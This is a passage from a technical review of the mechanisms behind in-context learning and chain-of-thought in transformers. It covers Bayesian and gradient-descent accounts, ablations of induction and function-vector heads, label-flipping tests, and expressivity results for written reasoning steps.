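Suppose m is 2, and the position one step back gets probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 for three tokens. These add up to 2.4, and the probabilities for two steps back add up to 0.6. If the step size leaves these totals unscaled, the softmax gives a weight of about 0.86 to one step back and 0.14 to two steps back.

D'Angelo and Flammarion built a three-layer attention-only transformer that does this exactly, and proved that its output is a first-order approximation of the Bayes-optimal prediction, which averages over all possible mixture weights and has no simple formula. Transformers trained from scratch had similar attention patterns and predictions, and deeper ones performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent. The task is still synthetic, but its discrete tokens and use of the softmax make it closer to language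 than linear regression is. The findings also show that a network can approximate Bayesian inference through gradient-based optimisation.

### Behaviour, algorithm and components

The two accounts are less opposed than they seem because they describe a model at different levels. The Bayesian account concerns input-output behaviour, namely which probabilities a model should assign after a given prompt. It would hold for any network with the right outputs, so it could apply to LSTMs as well as transformers. The gradient descent account describes an algorithm, a series of steps with intermediate results. The constructions by von Oswald and colleagues also describe components, because they specify what queries, keys and values must contain. The induction circuit account describes components too.

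Linear regression shows how one behaviour can be described as both inference and optimisation. When y = Wx is fitted to the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the weight W with the lowest squared error is 10/5 = 2. A Bayesian who expects W to be near zero will choose a lower value. If the prior and the noise are both normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable W is 10/6, or about 1.67. This value also minimises the squared error plus a penalty of W², so gradient descent on that penalised error converges to it. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) describe the algorithm they found as inference of the most probable model under the correct prior.

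Evidence at one level therefore only partly constrains the others. Near-optimal predictions support the Bayesian account, but many algorithms could produce them. Showing that a particular attention head isn't involved refutes a claim about components, but another head might still run the same algorithm.

### Does gradient descent happen in language models?

The match with gradient descent is clearest for a single linear layer, which can compute little else. For a fixed set of demonstrations, the layer multiplies the query by a matrix, and one gradient step on a linear model does the same. The result is still informative because training found the right matrix, but it doesn't show that a nonlinear network would learn gradient descent. The match weakened as the models became more realistic. GD++ fits the deeper models well, but it has extra parameters to tune, and the researchers chose it after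 plain gradient descent had failed to fit.

The probe evidence for deep models also has other possible explanations. In the 2023 experiments, probes predicted the next token better at each successive layer. This is expected if each layer improves a fitted model, but later layers in almost any network contain more information about the output. A second set of probes provides more specific evidence, because the rescaled inputs that the proposed algorithm should compute also became easier to decode with depth. However, the experiments did not intervene on those inputs to test whether the predictions depended on them.

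Language tasks also differ from regression, where the prompt contains everything needed to work out the rule. No procedure could calculate "Berlin" for Germany from "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo" alone. Von Oswald and colleagues agree that gradient descent on linear models can't explain all in-context learning in large models. They propose that MLPs first convert the inputs into a representation on which a linear fit is enough, and they showed this for fitting sine waves. If a language model represents countries so that a simple transformation maps them to their capitals, fitting that transformation could amount to recognising the task. This is possible in principle, but the sine-wave result is not evidence that language models do it.

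Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some set of weights makes a transformer run gradient descent. The second is that ordinary training on text produces such weights and that the resulting model uses gradient descent for any well-defined task. The constructions prove only the first claim, and experiments with the toy models also show that training on suitable synthetic data can find such weights.

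They then looked for signs of the second claim in real models:

- For the width of LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta with seven billion weights, the original construction requires over 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero. Far fewer were close to zero.
- The construction scales its output by one over the number of demonstrations. It doesn't explain how the model gets this number, and the formula breaks down when there are no demonstrations.
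- Over a stretch of GPT-J's training, its weights kept changing while its in-context accuracy on a news classification task stayed much the same. A proof for one particular set of weights therefore isn't enough.
- Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. LLaMA-7B's output probabilities changed when the team put eight demonstrations in ten different orders.

The first three of these objections apply more to one construction than to the algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues note that only the products of certain matrices have to match, so the separate matrices need not contain many zeros. A model could also represent the same information along different directions, which would fill in the zeros without changing the computation. Softmax already divides by a total, so the model may not need to count demonstrations.

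The objection about order is stronger, but it rules out only exact full-batch gradient descent. In a language model, each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the second layer receives demonstrations that the first layer updated using different amounts of context. For example, two layers of the simple construction with this restriction, each scaled by 0.1, can be given the demonstrations 1 → 2 and 2 → 2. For the query 3, they output 2.82 with the demonstrations in that order and 2.94 in the reverse order. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that stacked layers of this kind run a biased form of gradient descent, and they present an alternative algorithm meant to avoid this. Order sensitivity alone can't show whether a model uses such an approximation or a completely different mechanism.

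Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, or parts of it, on demonstrations with giving it the same demonstrations in a prompt. The two methods changed the output probabilities differently, and how they compared varied with the dataset and the number of demonstrations. This is good evidence against the view, which Shen and colleagues attribute to Dai and colleagues, that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the language model itself. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' account, in which the fitted model exists only in the activations and doesn't have to correspond to any part of the network's weights. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

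The argument for equivalence with fine-tuning has another problem. Without the softmax, the output of an attention head splits into a part from the demonstrations and a part from the rest of the prompt:

output = (W₀ + ΔW) × query, where ΔW = Σ valueᵢ keyᵢᵀ over the demonstrations

Any linear attention head, even one with random weights, can be split into W₀ and an added term ΔW, so the split alone does not make ΔW a gradient update. To be a gradient step, ΔW also has to reduce an error, which requires the values to encode how far each prediction is from its target.

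*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in language models and found that untrained models got similarity scores comparable to those of trained ones, even though untrained models can't learn in context. Such scores are therefore poor evidence for a shared mechanism. The paper also noted that ordinary gradient descent calculates the error at the top of a network and sends it down to adjust the lower layers, which can't happen within a forward pass. A version of gradient descent that respected this limit resembled in-context learning significantly more than the ordinary version did. If language models do something like gradient descent, it is more likely to be a layer-by-layer procedure than a copy of ordinary training.

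### Are the predictions Bayesian?

The Bayesian account makes few claims about a model's internals, so most tests of it examine the model's predictions. The 2023 survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* cites several supporting studies, including one in which transformers mimicked the Bayesian predictor even for kinds of function they had not seen in training. But Xie and colleagues' proof assumes that the model reproduces the training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept belongs to the family the model learned. In their experiments, larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss. Their theory does not explain this, because it considers only the data.

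Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a more basic requirement, called the martingale property. It applies to exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as flips of the same coin. A Bayesian's prediction for such data must on average stay the same after the Bayesian imagines further observations, because imagined data add no knowledge.

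For example, a Bayesian who starts with every bias of a coin equally likely and sees three heads in four flips gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Suppose this person invents the next flip using that probability. If it is heads, the estimate for the flip after that rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, the estimate falls to 4/7. The average is unchanged:

(2/3 × 5/7) + (1/3 × 4/7) = 2/3

Falck and colleagues tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian by letting language models continue a sequence of data many times and checking whether their average prediction drifted. They used three synthetic tasks with known statistics, and models that included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average prediction stayed stable over short continuations but drifted over longer ones in some settings. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning predicts.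 Falck and colleagues conclude that the results falsify the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian. They warn against using such models to fill in missing patients in a clinical trial, for example, because the result could depend on the order in which the model generates them.

Defenders of the Bayesian account can reply that order normally matters in text. A model trained on documents may treat a run of heads as the start of a pattern, and a Bayesian learner with that prior would also shift its predictions. In Xie and colleagues' hidden Markov models, too, the probability of a sequence depends on its order. On this view, the test refutes only priors under which order is irrelevant, not Bayesian inference in general. But if any failure can be blamed on an unknown prior, the account predicts little unless someone specifies the prior in advance. The tasks here were also simple enough for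 a good statistical learner to work out that order was irrelevant.

Models may also approximate Bayesian inference well over short stretches but accumulate small errors when they continue from their own output. The results for short continuations fit this explanation, but even there the models' estimates differed from those of a reference Bayesian model, so accumulated error can't be the only problem. Whether in-context learning is Bayesian may also vary with the task. *AutoElicit* (2024) approximates the internal model behind a language model's predictions before and after demonstrations, and checks for each task separately whether the change is a Bayesian update.

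## Which in-context mechanism a model uses

The proposed mechanisms for in-context learning could be alternatives, with one responsible for nearly all in-context learning in large models. They could also matter at different stages of training, with a model relying on copying early and on task recognition later. Or they could be parts of one process, with some heads finding relevant demonstrations and others turning them into a representation of the task. Researchers have tried to decide between these possibilities by removing heads from trained models, tracking heads through training, and writing prompts for which the mechanisms would produce different answers.

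### Removing each kind of head

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current token and copy what followed it, with the heads that supply function vectors. The study used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2.

They gave every head two scores. The induction score measures prefix matching on repeated random tokens, and the function-vector score measures the head's causal effect on shuffled prompts, which Todd and colleagues also used to rank heads. They classified the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads respectively, or about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 for each type.

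The induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly different heads. They did not overlap in seven models, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score. An experiment that removes induction heads may therefore also remove some of the model's function-vector ability.

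Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of a model's attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average. They compared the effects of removing function-vector heads, induction heads, and the same number of random heads. They measured accuracy with ten demonstrations per prompt on 19 tasks that they had not used to compute the function-vector scores. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads.

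To find out how much of this harm came from heads that do both jobs, the researchers repeated the experiment without removing those heads. When they removed induction heads, they kept any that ranked in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the other induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing the other function-vector heads still caused a large drop in performance. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

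This is good evidence that literal copying is not the main mechanism for these few-shot tasks, but the comparison favours function-vector heads in two ways. Their score measures a causal effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends. Testing on new tasks only partly removes this advantage. The induction score is also computed on random tokens, which have no meaning to match, so it can miss heads that match by meaning, such as the concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues found. Some of those heads may count as function-vector heads here. The results are therefore weaker evidence against matching by meaning than against copying tokens.

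### How the measure changes the winner

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt applied this measure to 10,000 passages of ordinary text, and the ranking of the two types of head reversed. In models with at least 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects narrowed as models grew.

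The measure can produce this reversal because it subtracts one loss from another. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If removing one group of heads raises both losses by 0.3, the difference is still 0.4, and those heads appear to contribute nothing. If removing another group raises only the later loss, from 2.6 to 2.8, the difference halves, even though this removal harms the model's predictions less.

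Function-vector heads could be like the first group if they identify the kind of text within 50 tokens and help by the same amount from then on. Copying becomes more useful as a text gets longer, because there are more names and phrases to repeat. Nobody has shown that this explains the reversal, but it would reconcile the finding that induction heads help a model use a long document with the finding that function-vector heads help it perform a task from demonstrations.

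### Heads that change their function

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising throughout training. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had at first scored as high on induction as dedicated induction heads, but their induction scores then fell. No function-vector head became an induction head.

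Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism, which replaces induction because it works better. This would not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads may still do induction but also perform other functions, which spreads out their attention and lowers their induction scores. But function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter, so in-context learning can't depend entirely on heads that combine induction with other functions. The order in which the two kinds of head appear in training is only correlational evidence, because nobody blocked induction heads from forming to see whether function-vector heads would still appear.

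### Four strategies in a two-layer model

In very small models, researchers can control the training data and trace the whole circuit. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of K randomly generated Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and each chain here had ten states. Each training sequence came from one chain, and the model had to predict the next state without being told which chain it was.

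It can do this by generalising (estimating the probabilities from the sequence alone) or by memorising (recognising one of the K chains and using probabilities stored in its weights). Either approach can use the frequencies of single states or of transitions between neighbouring states, which gives four strategies.

After the sequence A B A C A B A, counting states gives B a probability of 2/7, while counting transitions from A, as an induction head would, gives it 2/3. A model might instead have stored two equally likely chains that are identical except after A, where B follows 90% of the time in one and 20% in the other, and C follows otherwise. The observed transitions from A to B, C and B have probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 under the first chain and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 under the second. The first chain therefore has a probability of about 72%, and the model predicts B with probability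 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.2, or about 70%. With more data, the model would become nearly certain of one chain, but its predictions would be almost perfect only if the sequence came from a chain it had stored.

Each strategy corresponds to a phase of training and has its own circuit. Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how the model's predictions changed.

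| Strategy | First attention layer | Rest of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Count states | Averages over the sequence | The first MLP turns the average into a prediction |
| Count transitions | Copies the previous state to each position | The second attention layer acts as an induction head |
| Recognise the chain from its states | Averages over the sequence | The MLPs combine the average with the current state and retrieve a stored chain |
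| Recognise the chain from its transitions | Copies the previous state to each position | The first MLP encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the second MLP retrieves the probabilities |

The circuit that recognises transitions forms a task vector:

task vector = average of code(previous state, state) over the sequence

prediction = decode(current state, task vector)

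The code has to be nonlinear. If it added a vector for each of the two states, the average would encode how often each state occurred, but not which states followed which. When the team copied the task vector from one chain's sequence into a model reading a sequence from another chain, the model predicted according to the first chain. Hendel and colleagues had seen the same effect in language models, but in this model the whole circuit is known.

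### Two thresholds

The number of chains a model is trained on and the length of training determine which strategy it uses. All the models began by counting states. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains then learned to recognise those chains, at first from their states and gradually from their transitions. Models trained on more chains switched abruptly to counting transitions, so they could also predict chains they had never seen.

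Gibson and colleagues attribute this lower threshold to a race between circuits. Memorising more chains takes longer, but an induction circuit takes about as long to form however many chains there are. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more weight in the output, and the other receives weaker training signals. In each of 64 training runs with 94 chains, the model either formed an induction circuit early or had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

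The researchers tested this explanation by changing how quickly the model learned previous-state attention and how quickly it memorised. Slowing the learning of previous-state attention, without altering the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorising, by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, raised the threshold tenfold.

A higher threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to reflect limited capacity. Between the two thresholds, the model generalises at first but later memorises the training chains, which lowers its training loss but makes it worse on new chains. With more training chains, it generalises for longer before this happens. The fitted duration becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains, while a separate extrapolation from the share of memorised chains puts the threshold at about 5,000. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one hidden layer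 from the last MLP lowered the threshold tenfold, so the bottleneck is probably in retrieving the stored probabilities.

The task-vector circuit can also generalise. The simplified model did well on new chains without an induction head when the training chains were varied enough and its task vector could hold about 100 numbers, one for each possible transition. Under these conditions, it learned to read the transition frequencies from the vector. Finding a task vector in a language model therefore does not prove that the model is only recalling a task from training.

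### Competition during training

Earlier work had found a similar change in linear regression. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a fixed set of regression tasks and tested them on new ones. If the training tasks were only doubling and tripling, and the prompt gave 1 → 4 and 2 → 8 followed by the query 3, a memorising model would answer 9, because tripling is the closest rule it has learned, while a generalising model would answer about 12.

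With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising model. Their behaviour changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, more training examples per task brought them closer to memorising, but above it, closer to ridge regression, which works for any linear rule. The threshold was higher for larger models and lower with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

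Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such changes as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They treat a model's output as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising prediction. After N training steps, the log-odds of the memorising one are

log-odds = γN^(1−α) × (its advantage in training loss) − (its extra complexity)

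The complexity term depends on a third fitted number, β, in addition to α and γ. Memorising fits the training data better than generalising, but it is more complex because the model has to store every task. Early in training, complexity matters more, so the model generalises. As evidence accumulates, the loss term can outweigh the complexity term, favouring memorisation.

Suppose α is 0.5, γ times the loss advantage is 0.02, and the extra complexity is 10 (these numbers are invented). The two terms are equal when 0.02 × √N = 10, which is after 250,000 steps. If more varied tasks double the complexity to 20 and nothing else changes, the terms become equal after a million steps. The time before generalisation fades therefore grows more than proportionally with complexity, and Wurgaft and colleagues found such growth when they varied the number of tasks.

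Their formula closely predicted the outputs of small transformers in three settings. In linear regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. They also saw models move slowly towards memorising even with highly varied tasks, contrary to Raventós and colleagues' claim that such models only move closer to the general solution. The disagreement may partly be about time, because the formula allows the shift to memorising to take longer than any experiment would run. However, the formula describes only outputs, and it fits settings where two strategies explain nearly all of a model's behaviour.

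Strategies can also help each other form. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models without MLPs to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled characters and a third to classify, which belonged to the same class as one of the first two. Because each class kept the same label throughout training, a model could either copy the label from the matching example or memorise each class's label.

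To test whether the models used the labels in the prompt or the ones they had memorised, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, the models followed the prompt, and later they followed the memorised labels. Even then, they needed the correct label to appear somewhere in the prompt, though not necessarily next to the right character. The heads in the second layer attended to that label and copied it.

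These second-layer heads had earlier worked as induction heads. In the first layer, heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position, so the two strategies competed for that layer. Sharing the second layer, however, helped the model learn copying, which explains why copying appeared at all. On data that only copying could solve, a new model made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when the team gave it the second layer of a fully trained model.

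Models did not always lose in-context learning. Copying persisted when the matching example was the identical image rather than another drawing of the same character, and it also persisted in a 12-layer model with MLPs.

### From two layers to a large model

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce both matching and task recognition in the same architecture, and that the data can determine which one a model learns. They also show that one head can serve different strategies depending on its input from earlier layers, so in a large model, a head's attention pattern alone is poor evidence of its function.

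These experiments can't show how much each mechanism contributes in a large model. Text has no obvious equivalent of K, since nobody can count the tasks it contains, and some tasks occur millions of times more often than others. A large model might memorise common tasks and generalise on rare ones. It also has enough heads to run several circuits at once, whereas a two-layer model may have to lose one circuit to form another.

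In Pythia, as in Gibson and colleagues' small models, heads moved from induction towards a task representation during training. The small models got worse on new chains as this happened, while Pythia's few-shot accuracy kept rising. But the Pythia models could have learned most of their test tasks, such as antonyms and capital cities, from training text, so their ability to learn new rules could have declined without affecting these scores.

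### Random and flipped labels

Tests on a model's outputs can help separate recognising a known task from learning a new one. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that giving demonstrations random labels barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The models benefited from seeing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format, even when the labels were wrong. If a model classified film reviews as positive or negative by copying the label of the most similar demonstration, random labels would make it right only about half the time. The result suggests that these models recognised the task and used what they already knew. Singh and colleagues' models ended up with a similar strategy, in which a label had to be present but it did not matter which example it was paired with.

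Labels still have a strong effect when they are all the same. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models with up to eight billion weights on tasks such as labelling "barks, fetches sticks" as "dog" or "cat". The largest, Qwen3-8B, labelled descriptions of dogs correctly 86% of the time when the demonstrations used both labels equally. Its accuracy fell to 42% when seven of the eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", and to 0% when all eight were. The other models' accuracy also fell to 12% or less, but four of them had scored no more than 60% with balanced labels, so their results are less informative.

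When the demonstrations used five nonsense words as labels, four models gave those words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account, because varied nonsense contains no information about the task. But the demonstrations do show which words can serve as labels, so a Bayesian learner could make the same prediction.

Liu also found signs that a model can represent the right answer and then lose it in later layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, a logit lens readout favoured "dog" over "cat" in nearly every prompt at layers 9 to 11, even when all the demonstrations said "cat". By layer 14, the share of prompts where it favoured "dog" had fallen to zero with those demonstrations and to 49% with balanced labels, so the misleading labels explain only part of the loss.

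Flipped labels are a stricter test than random ones. Every positive review is labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive", so the examples follow a consistent rule that contradicts the labels' usual meanings. A model that only recognises the task as sentiment analysis will give the usual labels, while one that learns the mapping will give the flipped ones. A model could also produce flipped labels by copying them from similar reviews, so producing them doesn't prove that it learned the mapping.

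*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that the ability to follow flipped labels emerged as models got larger. GPT-3 models' accuracy fell to chance, but they did not adopt the opposite rule. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, weakened this ability. Training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it, even without flipped labels in the training data.

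More recent models show the same difficulty. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. On short film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 90% of the time without demonstrations and 93% with eight correctly labeled ones. With eight demonstrations whose labels were flipped, it gave the flipped label 53% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models can't redefine what labels mean. However, the models followed the flipped labels more often as demonstrations were added, so eight may not be enough.

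*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also supports this reading. A model learned flipped labels for financial news, but it needed many more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona. A formula that treats each demonstration as evidence predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.96. Results also depend on the task. The models in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) all learned flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text. They included state-space models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text, so attention heads can't be the only way to learn such a rule. Models with attention improved the most as demonstrations were added.

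Together, these tests suggest that demonstrations and prior knowledge both affect the answer, and that how much each matters depends on the task, the model and the number of demonstrations. Liu and Krishna Kumar tested models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Since the ability grew with scale in the 2023 experiments, these small models' failures are weak evidence about larger models.

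### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would need a large model with public weights and a task invented after its training. For example, creatures that live in water could be "dax" and all others "wug". A second set of prompts would use the opposite rule, with the same words and queries. Researchers would first find the heads that match by token, the heads that match by meaning and the function-vector heads, ranking all of them by their causal effect on answers to other invented tasks. They would then make three interventions:

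1. Redirect the matching heads to a demonstration with the wrong label. If the model copies, its answer should change to that label.
2. Replace the function-vector heads' outputs with those from a prompt with the opposite rule. If they carry the rule, "dax" and "wug" should switch for every query.
3. Redirect the matching heads again, but hold the function-vector heads' outputs fixed. If the answer no longer changes, the matching heads act through the function-vector heads, and the two accounts describe parts of one process.

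Repeating this with familiar tasks would show whether the model uses a different mechanism when it has already learned the rule during training. Intervening on random heads would serve as a control, and the researchers would have to check whether other heads compensate after each intervention.

Testing for gradient descent requires a task with numerical answers. In the one-step version, raising the answer to one demonstration by a small amount δ changes the prediction by (η/N) × δ × (xᵢ · x), where η is the learning rate, N is the number of demonstrations, xᵢ is that demonstration's input and x is the query. Changing the answer to even a dissimilar demonstration should therefore have a predictable effect, whereas a model that copies should respond mostly to changes in the closest match. A model that recognises which of a few known rules applies should hardly react until the change makes another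 rule more likely. In a language model, xᵢ and x would be internal representations, which researchers would have to identify before making exact predictions.

Researchers would have to intervene in training to test whether induction is a necessary stage. They could resume training from a checkpoint saved before step 1,000, suppress induction in one run but not in another, and see whether function-vector heads still form. Yin and Steinhardt propose an experiment of this kind. It would take several runs of each type, because Gibson and colleagues found that near a threshold, two runs on the same data can end up with different circuits.

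## Written steps as computation

In-context learning depends on text the user puts in the prompt, while a scratchpad is text the model writes itself. The most direct explanation of why a scratchpad helps is that each written token stores a result that later forward passes use.

A small example is parity, the task of deciding whether a row of bits contains an odd number of 1s (answer 1) or an even number (answer 0). A model can read the row from left to right and keep a running parity, which starts at 0 and flips at every 1. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, it writes the states 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last state is the answer. To write each state, the model needs only the previous state and one input bit.

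### The limit on a single pass

Theorists study what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights. They let the input grow while keeping the number of layers fixed, which also fixes the number of dependent steps in one pass. Such a model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that logic circuits can solve with the same number of layers of gates at every input length, if a gate can take a majority vote over many inputs. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without written steps place them inside this class.

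Suppose someone repeatedly rearranges five cups, and the model has to give the final order. Composing a long list of permutations of five objects like this is one of the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. If a fixed-depth transformer could do it in one pass for lists of any length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most theorists believe they are different, though nobody has proved it. With a scratchpad, the model can write down the order of the cups after every move, so it only has to work out one easy move at a time.

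Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove more generally that a fixed-depth transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. In their construction, the model writes one token per gate. The position encoding, a vector that marks each token's place in the text, also specifies the next gate and the location of its inputs. Attention fetches those inputs, the MLP computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as the next token. For example, in a circuit that computes NOT a and then combines the result with b in an AND gate, if a is 0 and b is 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate.

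Each written result re-enters the model at the first layer, so each pass computes at most one gate, even if the circuit has thousands of gates in a row. Li and colleagues use this to explain why rows of dots didn't help Wei and colleagues' models.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the benefit depends on the number of written steps. They credit Feng and colleagues with an earlier result for one modular arithmetic problem, which transformers can solve with written steps but probably not without them. Their own results cover whole classes of problems:

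| Written steps for n input tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, if anything |
| About n | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, which includes tracking the cups |
| Any polynomial, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of n = 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 10. Li and colleagues give a reason so few steps add little. If each written token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens allow only 1,024 different texts, and a large enough circuit can check all of them in parallel.

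Merrill and Sabharwal's proof treats the scratchpad as the tape of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time. The transformer has to find stored values by their numerical address, which is difficult because attention computes averages. A count of 3 appears as 3/10 at position 10 but as 3/7 at position 7, so comparing the two directly would fail. The proof pairs each fraction with 1 divided by the position, which gives (3/10, 1/10) and (3/7, 1/7). Both pairs point in the same direction as (3, 1), so the model can rescale them to the same length, which makes them identical and lets an attention head match them.

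### From possible to learned

These proofs rely on assumptions that real models don't meet exactly. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the precision of the model's numbers grows slowly with the length of the text, and each head divides its attention equally among the best matches. A position cannot attend to itself, and layers can rescale a chosen part of a vector instead of all of it. Li and colleagues keep the precision constant but allow different weights for each input length. In both cases, the claim that written steps add power to a fixed-depth transformer depends partly on unproved conjectures, such as the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

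Even without these assumptions, the theorems would show only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find those weights, and a trained model may write correct steps without using them. The limit on a single pass concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it does not establish that a model with 96 layers needs a scratchpad for a short problem.

A model can find the parity of a bit string by counting all the 1s in parallel and checking whether the total is odd, so the problem is in TC⁰. Pan and colleagues list parity among the problems that a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve, but Li and colleagues' results rule out a solution only if the model's numerical precision stays constant as the input grows. Writing out the running parity illustrates how written steps can work, but a model could find the answer without them.

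Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to test whether the theory predicts which tasks benefit from written steps. Some models learned to write partial results before the answer. Others received the same partial results as extra training targets, called hints, but had to produce them all in one pass and could not read them back. The comparison helps separate two benefits of a scratchpad, which gives a model both more to learn from and more steps to compute with.

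On compositions of five-object permutations, models with hints mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate for guessing one number out of five, while models with written steps solved the task. On addition modulo 7, which a model can do in parallel, shallow models with hints handled moderately long inputs, but written steps worked better on long ones. For repeated squaring, which probably has to be done in sequence, a single layer was enough once the model could write down each result. So training can find solutions that use the extra serial steps, at least when the training data contains the right steps.

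### The iteration head

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, worked out how a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer could compute a running parity, then trained such models and found the same mechanism in them. The model's text consists of the input bits, a mark for the end of the input, and the states it has written so far. Counting from the first bit of 1, 0, 1, 1, the end mark is at position 5. When the model is about to write the third state, the latest token is the second state, a 1 at position 7. The circuit then works as follows:

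1. The head in the first layer attends to the end mark and fetches its position, 5.
2. The first MLP calculates which input bit comes next: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The head in the second layer attends to position 3 and fetches the bit there, a 1.
4. The second MLP combines this bit with the latest state, also a 1, and the model writes 0.

The full sequence looks like this:

| State to write | Latest token | Input bit fetched | Result |
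|---|---|---|---|
| First | end mark (counts as 0) | 1, from position 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0, from position 2 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1, from position 3 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1, from position 4 | 1 |

The previous state is the current token, so it is already in the residual stream and no attention head has to retrieve it. The heads in this circuit attend to the end mark and the input, whereas Pan and colleagues describe iteration heads as attending to previously written tokens. Like an induction circuit, this circuit needs two heads in different layers, but its second head matches on a particular position instead of a repeated token.

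Cabannes and colleagues trained their models on rows of up to 32 bits. The attention patterns matched the predicted circuit and hardly varied with the values of the bits. Accuracy stayed perfect when the team blocked all attention except the two predicted routes, but fell almost to chance when they blocked either of those routes.

The heads do the same job regardless of the rule for updating the state, so they should transfer between tasks. The team trained a model to copy bits, then retrained only its second MLP on parity. It reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs (runs through the training data). In another experiment, the team first trained models for 200 epochs on a task where each new state is the old state times the input, plus 1, modulo 11. The models then switched to parity and solved it in fewer than 300 epochs in total, compared with about 1,000 for models trained only on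 parity.

This is good evidence that training on one step-by-step task can help with another, but the tasks shared the same layout and the models still needed some retraining. Models also found solutions other than iteration heads. Some models with shorter vectors attended only to every second input position and used an earlier layer to store two bits at each of those positions. One-layer models learned to write correct parity steps with a different circuit. Some of the smaller models did better on parity when they answered directly than when they wrote out steps, because summing as many as 32 bits was easier for them than subtracting positions.

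### Tracking a state through the text

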